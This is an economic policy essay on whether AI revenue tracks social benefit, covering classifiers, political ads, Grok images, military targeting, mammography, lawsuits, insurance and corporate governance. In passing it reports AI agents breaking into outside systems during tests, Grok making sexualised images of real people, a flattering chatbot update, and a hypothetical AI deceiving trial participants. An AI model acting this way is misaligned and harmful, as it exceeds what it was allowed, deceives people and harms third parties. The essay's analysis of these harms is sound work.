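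Anthropic relies on its own tests for newer models. It treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower biology threshold, which covers chemical and biological weapons that already exist in some form (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, September 2026). In November it judged that the stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, an independent commentator, agrees with that judgement but doubts that the tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

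The developer has assessed help with known weapons as a plausible risk. Help with novel weapons is still conjecture, but either kind of help could kill people who have never used Claude.

Anthropic does pay something towards reducing this risk. It runs classifiers, separate AI systems that check conversations and block dangerous ones. According to a company report cited in the blog post on Anthropic's draft prospectus, the latest version adds about 1 per cent to computing. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past it and found no method that worked on every kind of question.

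Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Even if the classifiers added 1 per cent to all of that spending, they would cost at most about $90 million per half-year, which is small compared with the company's revenue. Anthropic's willingness to pay for them is therefore weak evidence of whether a company would accept a safeguard that cost 20 per cent.

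### Political advertisements and sexualised images

Political groups spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the November 2026 US midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, Nieman Lab reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads* (2026). The money paid for showing the advertisements, so most of it presumably went to online platforms and broadcasters. The companies whose models made the images may have earned very little.

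Many of these AI-made campaign advertisements were harmless. Some used AI images in place of stock footage, which saves money and deceives nobody about anything important. But one showed a Texas Senate candidate delivering a monologue the candidate never gave. Fortune's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos made at least partly with AI, and more than 70 per cent of them didn't disclose its use.

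AI's ability to persuade can sell for a high price even when its social value is close to zero. In a two-way race, any vote one candidate gains is a vote the other doesn't get, so campaigns will pay for better advertisements even if the two sides' efforts cancel out. Society benefits only if voters learn something true or campaigns spend less on production, and it is harmed if voters come to believe something false. Neither the $187 million nor the count of undisclosed videos measures how many votes changed, so damage to elections is a plausible risk that has not yet been measured.

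The harm is much clearer with sexualised images of real people. In January 2026, users of the social network X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

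The company first limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers. For a few days, anyone who wanted to edit a photograph of a real woman to show her in revealing clothes could buy a subscription to do it there, while the woman received nothing and had no say. Within a week, the company said it had stopped Grok from making such edits to images of real people on X.

The estimate counts images, not injuries, and a campaign group has a reason to look for large numbers. But it would have to be wrong by an enormous factor to change the conclusion, because the only benefit is the user's amusement, and a developer can block such requests while still letting users edit other pictures. Companion chatbots and flattery mostly raise the question of whether users are mistaken about their own good, whereas here the users got what they wanted and harmed other people.

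### Choosing targets in the Iran war

Armed forces buy AI to find and strike targets faster. In the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, the US military used Maven, a system that the software company Palantir supplies. Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

One strike in the war hit a school in the city of Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026), Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

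Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, although the company was already in dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, 2026).

The deaths have been counted, but AI's contribution to them has not been measured. An old map or a wrong address in a database could have led to the same strike without any AI. AI plausibly sped up the targeting. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many teams work in parallel and armies prepare targets in advance, but people who check more targets in the same time are still likely to miss more mistakes. To find out whether that happened in Minab, investigators would need records of who reviewed the target, for how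 long and with what information.

Revenue from military AI is an especially poor guide to its social benefit. Governments buy it for military advantage, and whether that advantage makes the world better depends on the war. People who disagree about the war will disagree about the software's benefit even if they agree on how it performed.

Governments probably do tend to be cautious buyers, as Gertz and Kilcrease say, but a military buyer is most cautious about failures that hurt its own side, such as leaked plans or strikes on its own troops. The laws of war require armed forces to protect foreign civilians too, yet those civilians have no vote in the buyer's elections and no contract with the supplier. There is no sign so far that any AI supplier has paid anything for the deaths in Minab.

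### Reading mammograms

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening illustrates a good case. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026), published in the Lancet, reports the full results. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening in which radiologists had help from AI.

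In a trial of AI-supported cancer screening, sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening out of all those found then or before the next screening, was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without it. False alarms did not increase. Earlier results from the same trial, which ecancer summarised in January 2026, showed that AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

Screening can find slow-growing cancers that would never have made the woman ill, and treating those does harm. A fall in cancers that appear between screenings, which are often the dangerous ones, is a better sign of benefit than a rise in cancers found. These cancers were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

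The interests of buyer, seller and patient align unusually well for cancer-screening software. The health service pays for the software and saves on radiologists' time, but it also pays to treat the cancers that screening misses. It therefore has a reason to care about accuracy as well as price, much as an insurer would pay for a vaccine to avoid paying for cures. Researchers could also measure the result within a few years because every missed cancer eventually shows up in medical records.

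The seller probably earns little from this. Suppose a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour and costs $150 an hour, so each reading costs $3. Two readings per woman cost $6, and cutting that by 44 per cent saves $2.64. If hospitals paid the whole saving to the software company for 100 million women a year, it would earn $264 million, less than 1 per cent of what businesses spent on AI coding tools in 2026. These numbers are invented, and a hospital might pay extra for finding more cancers, but the estimate would have to be far too low for mammography to rival programming as a market.

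The trial tested specialised image-reading software, not a frontier model, so it is better evidence of what AI can do for patients than of what the largest developers will choose to build. A developer with a limited number of chips and researchers would earn more by improving its coding agent.

### Eight capabilities compared

These capabilities rank differently by revenue than by measured benefit. Coding earns by far the most and probably does a great deal of good, but the mammography trial provides much stronger evidence of benefit, in a far smaller market. The riskiest capabilities don't necessarily sell best either. Help with biology has no visible revenue of its own, and automated research has no customers at all. Developers get both capabilities by building the general models that make money from programming, so cutting off the income from a dangerous use would often do little to stop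 the capability from developing.

In the table, "plausible" and "conjecture" describe harms whose size nobody has measured. Job losses are left aside.

| Capability | What buyers pay | Measured benefit | Measured harm | Unmeasured harm | Who bears the risk | What the seller pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding and finding flaws | $34 billion from businesses in 2026 | Over 1,400 Microsoft flaws fixed in one month | Exploited flaws have probably doubled; AI's share is unclear | Plausible: attacks through known but unfixed flaws | Software users and maintainers | The cost of finding and reporting flaws, and some lost sales |
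| Autonomous agents | Mostly included in coding | No separate figure | Break-ins to outside systems during tests | Plausible: more break-ins as agents get wider access. Conjecture: a disaster too large to insure | Owners of other systems; in a disaster, everyone | Unsettled for ordinary damage, a small fraction for a disaster |
| Automated AI research | Nothing directly; a 12-week lead might bring in up to $2.4 billion | Disputed | None | Plausible: faults passed on to later models. Conjecture: loss of control | Everyone | Its own safety work, but almost none of the possible loss |
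| Biology | No separate figure | No separate figure | None | Plausible: help with known weapons. Conjecture: help with novel ones | Everyone | At most about $90 million per half-year for classifiers |
| Political persuasion | $187 million, mostly for showing the advertisements | None | None on votes | Plausible: voters believe false advertisements | Voters and candidates | Probably very little |
| Sexualised images of real people | An X subscription, for a few days | None | About 3 million images in 11 days | Plausible: lasting distress and harassment | The people pictured | The cost of blocking requests, and any later penalties |
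| Military targeting | No separate figure | Faster strikes, whose value depends on the war | About 120 children killed in one strike; AI's role is disputed | Plausible: people check each target less carefully | Civilians | Nothing so far, as far as is known |
| Reading mammograms | Probably little | About 7 more of every 100 cancers caught, and 44% less reading | No increase in false alarms | Plausible: treatment of cancers that would have done no harm | Patients | Lost sales if accuracy falls |

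## Whether customers, investors and courts reward safety

AI developers pay for little of the harm their models could do to outsiders, but they may still have commercial reasons to prevent it. A bank won't keep paying for an agent that leaks its customers' data. A scandal can send users to a rival, a court can award damages, and an insurer can charge a careless company more. Investors who expect these losses will pay less for the company's shares. If the losses are large enough, safety measures save the company more than they cost, and governments don't have to require them.

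Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer has a 10 per cent chance each year of an incident that does $5 billion of damage. A safeguard would halve this chance and cost $100 million a year. It would prevent $250 million of damage a year on average, but the developer would profit from it only if an incident would cost the company itself more than $2 billion, or 40 per cent of the damage.

Whether it would cost that much depends on who gets hurt. Customers who are hurt can leave, and the lost sales might easily exceed $2 billion. People who aren't customers have to sue, which means finding out which model hurt them and showing that its developer was responsible. A disaster that costs trillions is even harder to deter with the threat of lost sales or lawsuits, because a company can't lose more than it is worth, and customers, courts and insurers mostly react to things that have already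 happened.

### What different customers ask for

Gertz and Kilcrease expect businesses to demand more safety than consumers do. A power company that lets an AI agent run part of its systems could face lawsuits if the agent fails, and it has IT staff who can watch for odd behaviour. If most AI revenue comes from such buyers, developers may compete to show that their models are reliable. They would also have many cautious buyers left to win over, since only 18 per cent of businesses used AI in the US Census Bureau surveys that Gertz and Kilcrease cite.

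A business will pay extra for a safer model only if it can tell that the model is safer. Developers publish a "model card" with each release, describing the model and its test results, but these cards follow no common format and are written mainly for technical readers. Independent testers such as METR also write mostly for researchers. Gertz and Kilcrease think a business could therefore buy a riskier system than it wanted, or give up and buy nothing.

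Suppose a business would pay $100 for a safe model and $70 for a risky one, and half the models on sale are risky. If the business can't tell which models are safe, it will pay at most $85 for any of them. A developer that spends another $20 making its model safe gets the same price as before, so it loses the $20.

Businesses pay mainly for their own protection. They want an AI agent that doesn't delete their files, and some of the work that prevents such deletions also makes the agent less likely to break into somebody else's computer. They have much less reason to pay for a safeguard that protects only strangers, such as a block on questions about biological weapons.

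Consumers probably care even less about harm to strangers. Gertz and Kilcrease suggest that people worry about thieves stealing their own data but not about whether their chatbot makes cyberattacks easier in general. Users did force OpenAI to withdraw the HH update within days, but they could see for themselves that it was flattering them.

Governments are responsible for whole populations, so they have more reason than other customers to care about catastrophes. They can also write safety standards into their contracts, which the rest of the industry may then adopt. But they can also demand fewer safeguards. Gertz and Kilcrease also worry that developers will put fewer safeguards on models meant only for internal use, although fewer people could misuse those models.

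### The suits against OpenAI

Families have sued OpenAI over deaths they blame on ChatGPT. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports on a mother who says the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT made a plan for their daughter to reduce the medicine that controlled her seizures. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group representing some of the plaintiffs, announced a suit in October over the death of a 15-year-old.

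*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 new complaints from 13 and 14 October. Eight came from state attorneys general, and Florida had already sued in June. Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen earlier suits, many of which California's courts have combined into one proceeding. The October suits are at an early stage, so their claims are still allegations.

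The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents and other customers that its products were safe when they were not. Deception may be easier to prove than a claim that ChatGPT caused a particular death, because a state can usually penalise a company for deceiving consumers without showing how each one was harmed. The states also complain about agents that break into computers, citing the Hugging Face incident, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents. The suits could therefore cover some harm to people who are not OpenAI's customers.

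A private person injured by a ChatGPT user has a harder case to make. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a suit in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that the company could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

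Companies may settle before a court decides such questions. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, agreed to settle lawsuits brought by several families, without disclosing the terms. Meta settled with state attorneys general in August over teenagers' use of social media, and Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the claims against OpenAI are similar. Settlements can change a company's behaviour, but when the terms are secret, other developers can't learn how much they would have to pay over a similar death.

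Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over claims that it used pirated books is the clearest case of a developer paying. EconoFact notes that the company is reportedly using some of its own funds. The settlement equals about eight days of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Authors had unusual advantages because they could sue as a group and US copyright law allows fixed damages for each work, so they did not have to prove how much each of them had lost.

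Most people harmed by AI will find it harder to get compensation. If one victim in five sues and wins, and courts award exactly the damage done, the developer pays 20 per cent of the total. In the example of the $100 million safeguard, the developer would have to pay twice that share for the safeguard to be worth buying. Awards would have to be five times the damage to make up for the victims who never collect. US courts can award extra damages to punish a company, but usually only for especially bad conduct.

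### What insurers cover

An insurer that charges safe companies less rewards them every year, even if no accident happens. For a while, though, ordinary business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered many AI-related losses at no extra charge. Coverage lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons (2026) in *Arising Out of AI?*.

US insurers are now excluding losses linked to generative AI. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for the industry, has written several such exclusions, the broadest of which removes cover for injuries and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that by the end of July 2026 insurers had filed 4,078 of these exclusions with state regulators, up from none a year earlier, and that 2,369 were in force. A builder who used AI for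 a single estimate might not be covered for a later accident on that job.

These filings don't show how many customers have lost their cover. An insurance lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) expects insurers to adopt the exclusions but says they are still deciding how broad to make them. Insurers in other countries may choose differently. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers have begun to cover AI explicitly.

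Lyons thinks the insurers' worry is reasonable, because they have few past claims to learn from and one faulty system can produce thousands of claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim in a given year. It expects to pay $10 million a year. If the accidents are unrelated, claims will exceed $20 million less than once in 500 years. If all the businesses use the same model and it only ever fails for all of them at once, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average annual payout is the same, but the insurer needs about 50 times as much in reserve.

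If an exclusion leaves a large company without cover, the company pays the whole claim itself, so it has more reason to be careful than an insured one. A small company may instead go bankrupt, and the injured person then gets only what the company owned. Rosanes found no replacement policy that state regulators had approved. By contrast, when insurers excluded hacking from ordinary policies, separate insurance against it was already on sale.

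Start-ups are trying to fill the gap. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, which wants to monitor every AI agent a company runs, block bad decisions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Harbor would profit from preventing accidents, so this kind of insurance could reward safety. But it has raised only $10 million, so it can't cover large losses alone.

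AI developers have trouble buying enough insurance. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million is less than three days of OpenAI's current revenue. OpenAI has also considered setting aside investors' money to insure itself. That would help it pay victims, but no outside insurer would check its safety and set a premium based on it.

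### What a company with a social mandate should charge

Investors have a reason to care about harm to the public only when it also harms the company. A prospectus exists to warn investors about their own possible losses, so one would expect any company's to say little about the risks to everyone else. Chakravorti (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's prospectus in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*.

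A company can also decide to care about the public directly. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and before the share sale Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to value it less. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, work out how such a company should set its prices. Their starting point is the standard rule for a monopolist, which they change by adding one term, *M*:

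*(price − marginal cost) ÷ price = M ÷ ε*

Marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit, and *ε* is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1 per cent. A company that wants only profit has an *M* of 1. Three other motives change it:

- Caring about everyone's income lowers *M*, because a lower price lets more people use the AI.
- Caring about inequality raises *M* if the AI competes with poor workers and lowers it if the AI competes with rich ones.
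- Wanting to avoid sudden wage losses raises *M*, most of all in the short run, before workers have had time to adjust.

Suppose AI can do a day's work at a marginal cost of $30, and *ε* is always 2. The table sets the profit of a purely profit-seeking company at 100 and leaves out any losses to workers.

| What the company wants | *M* | Price | Units sold | Profit | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
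| Profit only | 1 | $60 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Profit and wide access | 0.5 | $40 | 225 | 75 | 300 |
| Profit and stable jobs | 1.2 | $75 | 64 | 96 | 160 |

The company that wants wide access gives up 25 in profit, and its buyers gain 100. Lehr and Restrepo then apply their formula to 525 US occupations, assuming AI can do each job at half the cost of a worker. For every occupation, the gains from cheaper AI are much larger than the harm from greater inequality, so a company that cares about welfare should price closer to cost. A company that cares equally about welfare and stable jobs should charge roughly the profit-maximising price at first and lower it later.

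This conflicts with the tax on automation that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend. Lehr and Restrepo argue that a company with little competition already keeps AI expensive, so a tax would hurt buyers further and protect few workers. Their argument is weaker where developers compete hard on price, and they find that harm to workers matters more as competition increases. Restrepo advises Anthropic on economics, and developers would welcome the conclusion about taxes but not the advice to accept lower profits.

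Lehr and Restrepo deliberately leave out existential risk, so a company can't use their formula to decide whether to release a dangerous model. The formula also doesn't cover whether investors and rivals would let the company keep giving up a quarter of its profit.

### How companies drift towards profit

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales give a reason to doubt that investors will reward safety. They use "amoral drift" for the tendency of public companies to abandon social commitments over time, even when many of their shareholders value those commitments.

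Imagine a shareholder with $10,000 of shares in a careful company. A bidder who plans to abandon the company's safeguards offers $11,000 for the shares. The shareholder would give up $5,000 to stop the takeover, but these shares have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome. Refusing to sell is therefore worth 5 cents to the shareholder and costs $1,000. Other shareholders reason the same way, so the bidder wins. Directors who foresee this may drop the safeguards themselves to keep control.

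*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against this danger by limiting shareholders' power but overlooked another. They gave valuable shares or rights to future profits to "superstakeholders", the chapter's term for people and companies they couldn't do without, such as skilled researchers and the technology companies that supply computing power.

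In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board, which had no duty to make money for investors, dismissed Sam Altman. Employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power and offered jobs to all of them. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him soon left. Three months later, employees sold shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, so they had a lot to lose if the company fell apart.

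The chapter presents its account of the motives as speculation. Staff may have supported Altman because they trusted him or thought the board had behaved badly. Whatever their reasons, the board had full legal authority but could not use it against the people who did the work and the company that owned the computers.

One remedy discussed in the chapter is to give employees more shares if the company meets safety goals. But safety is hard to measure, and such awards usually depend on about three years of results, while the worst harm might come much later.

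### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Anthropic went public with strong protection against takeovers. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) explains that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects most of the board. The seven co-founders hold, through a holding company, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. The founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and can do so without losing this vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

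The bidder in the example could not buy this company without the founders' consent. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The Harvard chapter noted in early 2025 that the company and its larger shareholders could sue the trustees, but that shareholders would have little reason to sue over a decision that was profitable and unsafe.

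The founders therefore have the power to put safety ahead of profit, but the share structure does not require them to. They also face pressure from outside. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, almost 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company will pay this over many years and expects to grow, but commitments this large would make it hard to slow down, whoever controlled the board.

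### What restraint has cost Anthropic

Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

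In upholding Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk, the appeals court majority accepted the argument that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, describes both rulings. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

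A large customer punished a developer for setting limits, the opposite of what advocates of market discipline predict. But the direct cost looks bearable, because Anthropic takes in more from other customers in six weeks than the US federal government committed to all AI contracts in 2026. The designation could also deter companies that sell to the Pentagon from buying from Anthropic, and their spending is harder to estimate. Some other customers may trust Anthropic more because it refused. Its revenue grew quickly during the dispute, but nobody knows how fast it would have grown otherwise.

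Anthropic has been less willing to slow down its research alone, and in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. A pause would be expensive, because customers would soon move to rivals' newer models. Money may not have been the only reason, since even a charity might decide that pausing alone achieved too little if rivals would build the same systems a few months later. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but that other measures to slow development have to apply to the whole industry.

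In November the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) lists Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark among the signatories. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Investors seem not to have minded much, since Anthropic's share sale set a record and the share price jumped on the first day of trading.

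### How to find out whether safety pays

Now that Anthropic's shares trade publicly, researchers can track how their price changes when a model causes harm. With the company valued at $1.5 trillion, a 1 per cent fall costs shareholders $15 billion, enough to pay for many safeguards. Researchers would have to compare the fall with how other AI companies' shares moved that day. If every developer's shares fell together, investors would be expecting stricter rules or weaker demand for AI in general, and a careful company would have gained no advantage over a careless one.

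Customers' spending would be more direct evidence. Firms such as Ramp can already see which developers businesses pay each month, so they could check whether customers left after an incident and later came back. A developer could also offer randomly chosen businesses the same model with and without an independent safety audit, at different prices. If the businesses paid more for the audited version only when the audit covered risks to themselves, customer demand would not reliably protect other people.

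The Pentagon dispute allows a similar comparison. If defence contractors cut their spending on Claude much more than similar companies without military customers did, the difference would give a rough estimate of how much revenue the designation cost. If Claude's sales to hospitals or European governments grew faster than rivals' sales did, that would suggest that refusing the Pentagon had won back some business.

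Insurers could show whether safety lowers a company's costs by publishing what they charge developers and AI users with different safeguards. A discount for companies that monitor their agents would mean that companies were starting to pay according to their risk of ordinary accidents. It would be little evidence that the same is true of catastrophes, because every policy has a maximum payout, and a safeguard that prevents only losses above that limit saves the insurer nothing.

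## How payment could be made to follow benefit

Customers, courts and investors mostly reward the kinds of safety that protect customers and investors. Governments and charities can change what companies get paid for by funding useful capabilities that few people would buy and by charging developers for harm that would otherwise fall on outsiders. People who agree that profit is a poor guide to social benefit still disagree about whether anyone can correct the problem without doing more damage than it does.

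### Useful tools with few buyers

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes AI tools that could be very valuable and yet have hardly any customers. Forethought is a research organisation concerned with existential risks, which are threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. It sorts the tools into three groups:

- Tools for better judgement help people see problems coming, for example by making forecasts or checking facts.
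- Tools for coordination help rivals reach agreements and keep them. An AI inspector might check that a country is obeying a treaty without revealing its other secrets.
- Tools for particular risks include AI systems that do safety research, protect computers from theft or watch for the spread of a dangerous virus.

Forethought expects the market to build many of these tools eventually, and finds it hard to imagine a funder bringing an important one forward by decades. But AI offers more opportunities than there are people and money to pursue them. Tools with an obvious commercial use get built first, and funders could probably speed those up by only weeks or months. Forethought thinks funders could speed up tools that are harder to imagine or that earn less by many months or even years. These estimates are based on judgement, not data.

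A few months could still matter. Suppose a model that can help design a virus will appear in 20 months, and the market will produce a good detection system in 24. A funder who brings the detection system forward by six months would close the four-month gap in which people would have had no protection.

Funders can collect training data, write tests for developers to aim at, or persuade AI companies to set aside computing power. They risk paying for something that would have happened anyway. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) accepts that companies may do less of the work once a charity starts doing it, and that better AI may soon make the same work almost free. It recommends choosing tools that companies have little commercial incentive to build, and work that is slow to automate, such as biological experiments.

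One advantage of speeding up a good tool is that a single funder can do it alone. If a funder instead persuades one company to drop a harmful product, another may build it. But some good tools also carry risks. Forethought warns that coordination tools could help a small group hold on to power, or could make threats more credible.

### Promising to buy in advance

A funder can also promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet. In an advance market commitment, donors agree to pay a set price for a product that meets a set standard, and pay nothing if nobody makes one.

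The best-known example involved a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Companies had little reason to supply poor countries, whose governments could pay only a few dollars a dose. Five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to a scheme that began in 2009. A company that joined had to supply an agreed number of doses each year for ten years at no more than $3.50 each. In return, it received a share of the $1.5 billion in proportion to how much of the target of 200 million doses a year it agreed to supply.

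Pfizer and GSK each began by promising 30 million doses a year. That was 15 per cent of the target, so each could earn $225 million from the fund. The fund paid an extra $3.50 a dose, which doubled the price to $7 for about the first 64 million doses from each company. Over ten years, each company would sell 300 million doses at an average of $4.25.

By 2020, companies had developed three vaccines under the scheme and more than 150 million children had received one. Kremer, Snyder and the economist Jonathan Levin estimated that these vaccinations had saved 700,000 lives. The $1.5 billion comes to about $2,100 per life saved, although buyers also had to pay the ordinary price of the doses.

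Some of those lives would have been saved without the scheme. Pfizer and GSK already had their vaccines in late-stage development, and Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, complained that donors were subsidising two rich companies. The case is therefore good evidence that a commitment can get a nearly finished product made in large quantities, but much weaker evidence that it can get a new one invented.

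A similar promise could pay for an AI tutor for children in poor countries. Suppose donors offer $10 per child per year for up to 20 million children, or up to $200 million a year, if governments add $1 per child. The contract would have to define the result, perhaps a gain in reading after a year, and name an independent body to measure it with a test the developer hasn't seen. Requiring governments to contribute would help show that schools want the tutor.

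The contract would also have to deal with how quickly AI changes. If prices keep falling at their recent pace, a service that costs $10 today might cost 90 cents in two years. If the donors' price stayed at $10, most of the money would become profit. A developer may also replace the model behind a tutor several times a year, whereas a vaccine stays the same after testing, so the contract would have to say which changes require a new trial.

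The donors' promise has to be large enough to cover the risk of failure. If research costs $20 million and has a 1 in 4 chance of success, a developer needs at least $80 million in profit from the successful product to break even. With a grant, the donors would spend only $20 million but lose it three times out of four.

Advance commitments work best when everyone can recognise success. Donors could score a forecasting tool against what later happens, but defining a good AI negotiator would be much harder, and nobody knows how to write a contract for "AI that will remain safe however capable it becomes". Grants probably suit the last two better. When buyers want a product to be ready but rarely used, as with new antibiotics, they can pay a subscription instead of paying by the dose.

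### Taxing what governments can measure

A government can charge for harm with a tax. To set the right rate, it has to know how much harm each taxed unit does, but it doesn't have to trace the damage to whoever caused it. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, points out that a tax suits carbon emissions. A tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, and nobody could trace a particular flood to a particular power station.

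Electricity for data centres is a similar case, because utilities already meter it. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax tied directly to data centre electricity use, which Faivre and Cen describe as apparently the first in the US. They also note that a tax can fund the inspectors and auditors that other rules need, and that Congress can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need more votes in the Senate.

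A developer would owe the same electricity tax whether its model was used to teach children or to hack into hospital computers. Adding a safeguard wouldn't reduce the bill, and might raise it slightly. The tax would therefore do almost nothing to reduce the risk from each use. Companies can also move their computing to places with lower taxes.

A general tax on AI could easily make things worse. In the earlier example, an improvement gives buyers $100 million of benefit they don't pay for and takes $74 million from rivals, so the developer has too little reason to invest, before counting any harm to outsiders. If the improvement also does $50 million of harm to outsiders, the right policy is a charge of $24 million. If it does only $10 million of harm, the right policy is a subsidy of $16 million. An official who can't tell which of these harm estimates is closer to the truth doesn't know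 whether to tax or to subsidise.

Setting more precise taxes requires even more knowledge. The tax on automated jobs needed to correct the layoff trap depends on how quickly laid-off workers find comparable work. In Pinter's model, cutting investment helps in software but can hurt in devices.

### Making developers pay for near misses

Weil, a law professor, argues that harm from AI will usually be easier to trace than harm from carbon, and would make strict liability the main form of AI governance. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the damage its system causes even if the developer took reasonable care. This gives the developer a reason to look for new safety measures as well as follow the standard ones, and a court doesn't have to decide how careful the developer should have been.

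This doesn't by itself solve the problem of a disaster whose damages exceed what the company can pay. Weil proposes charging the company for that risk when a smaller accident reveals it. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so the company also pays $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million to each victim.

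The developer in this example pays for the whole risk only if such a system is certain to cause an accident that reaches court. If only one in ten such systems does, the developer expects to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, and the award would have to be ten times as large to cover the full risk. Even the original award is 200 times the victims' losses. As Weil acknowledges, US courts dislike such high multiples and usually require proof of malice or recklessness, so legislators would probably have to change the law. Weil also suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that part of the punitive damages could go into an AI safety fund.

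The jury has to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil replies that every policy depends on such an estimate, and that a jury makes it after a system has failed, when more is known. This is a good answer to those who prefer testing before release, but the jury's estimate could still be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A developer could release its model only if it found an insurer or had enough capital to insure itself. The law would have to define those capabilities and set the amounts of cover. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, add that insurance probably won't work without liability, because a company that doesn't expect to pay damages has no losses to insure.

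Insurers are retreating from AI, which makes this requirement much stricter than it sounds. A rule requiring $20 billion of cover, far more than OpenAI reportedly had in 2025, would effectively ban any company that couldn't set the money aside itself. Anthropic has enough cash to do that, but a start-up wouldn't have.

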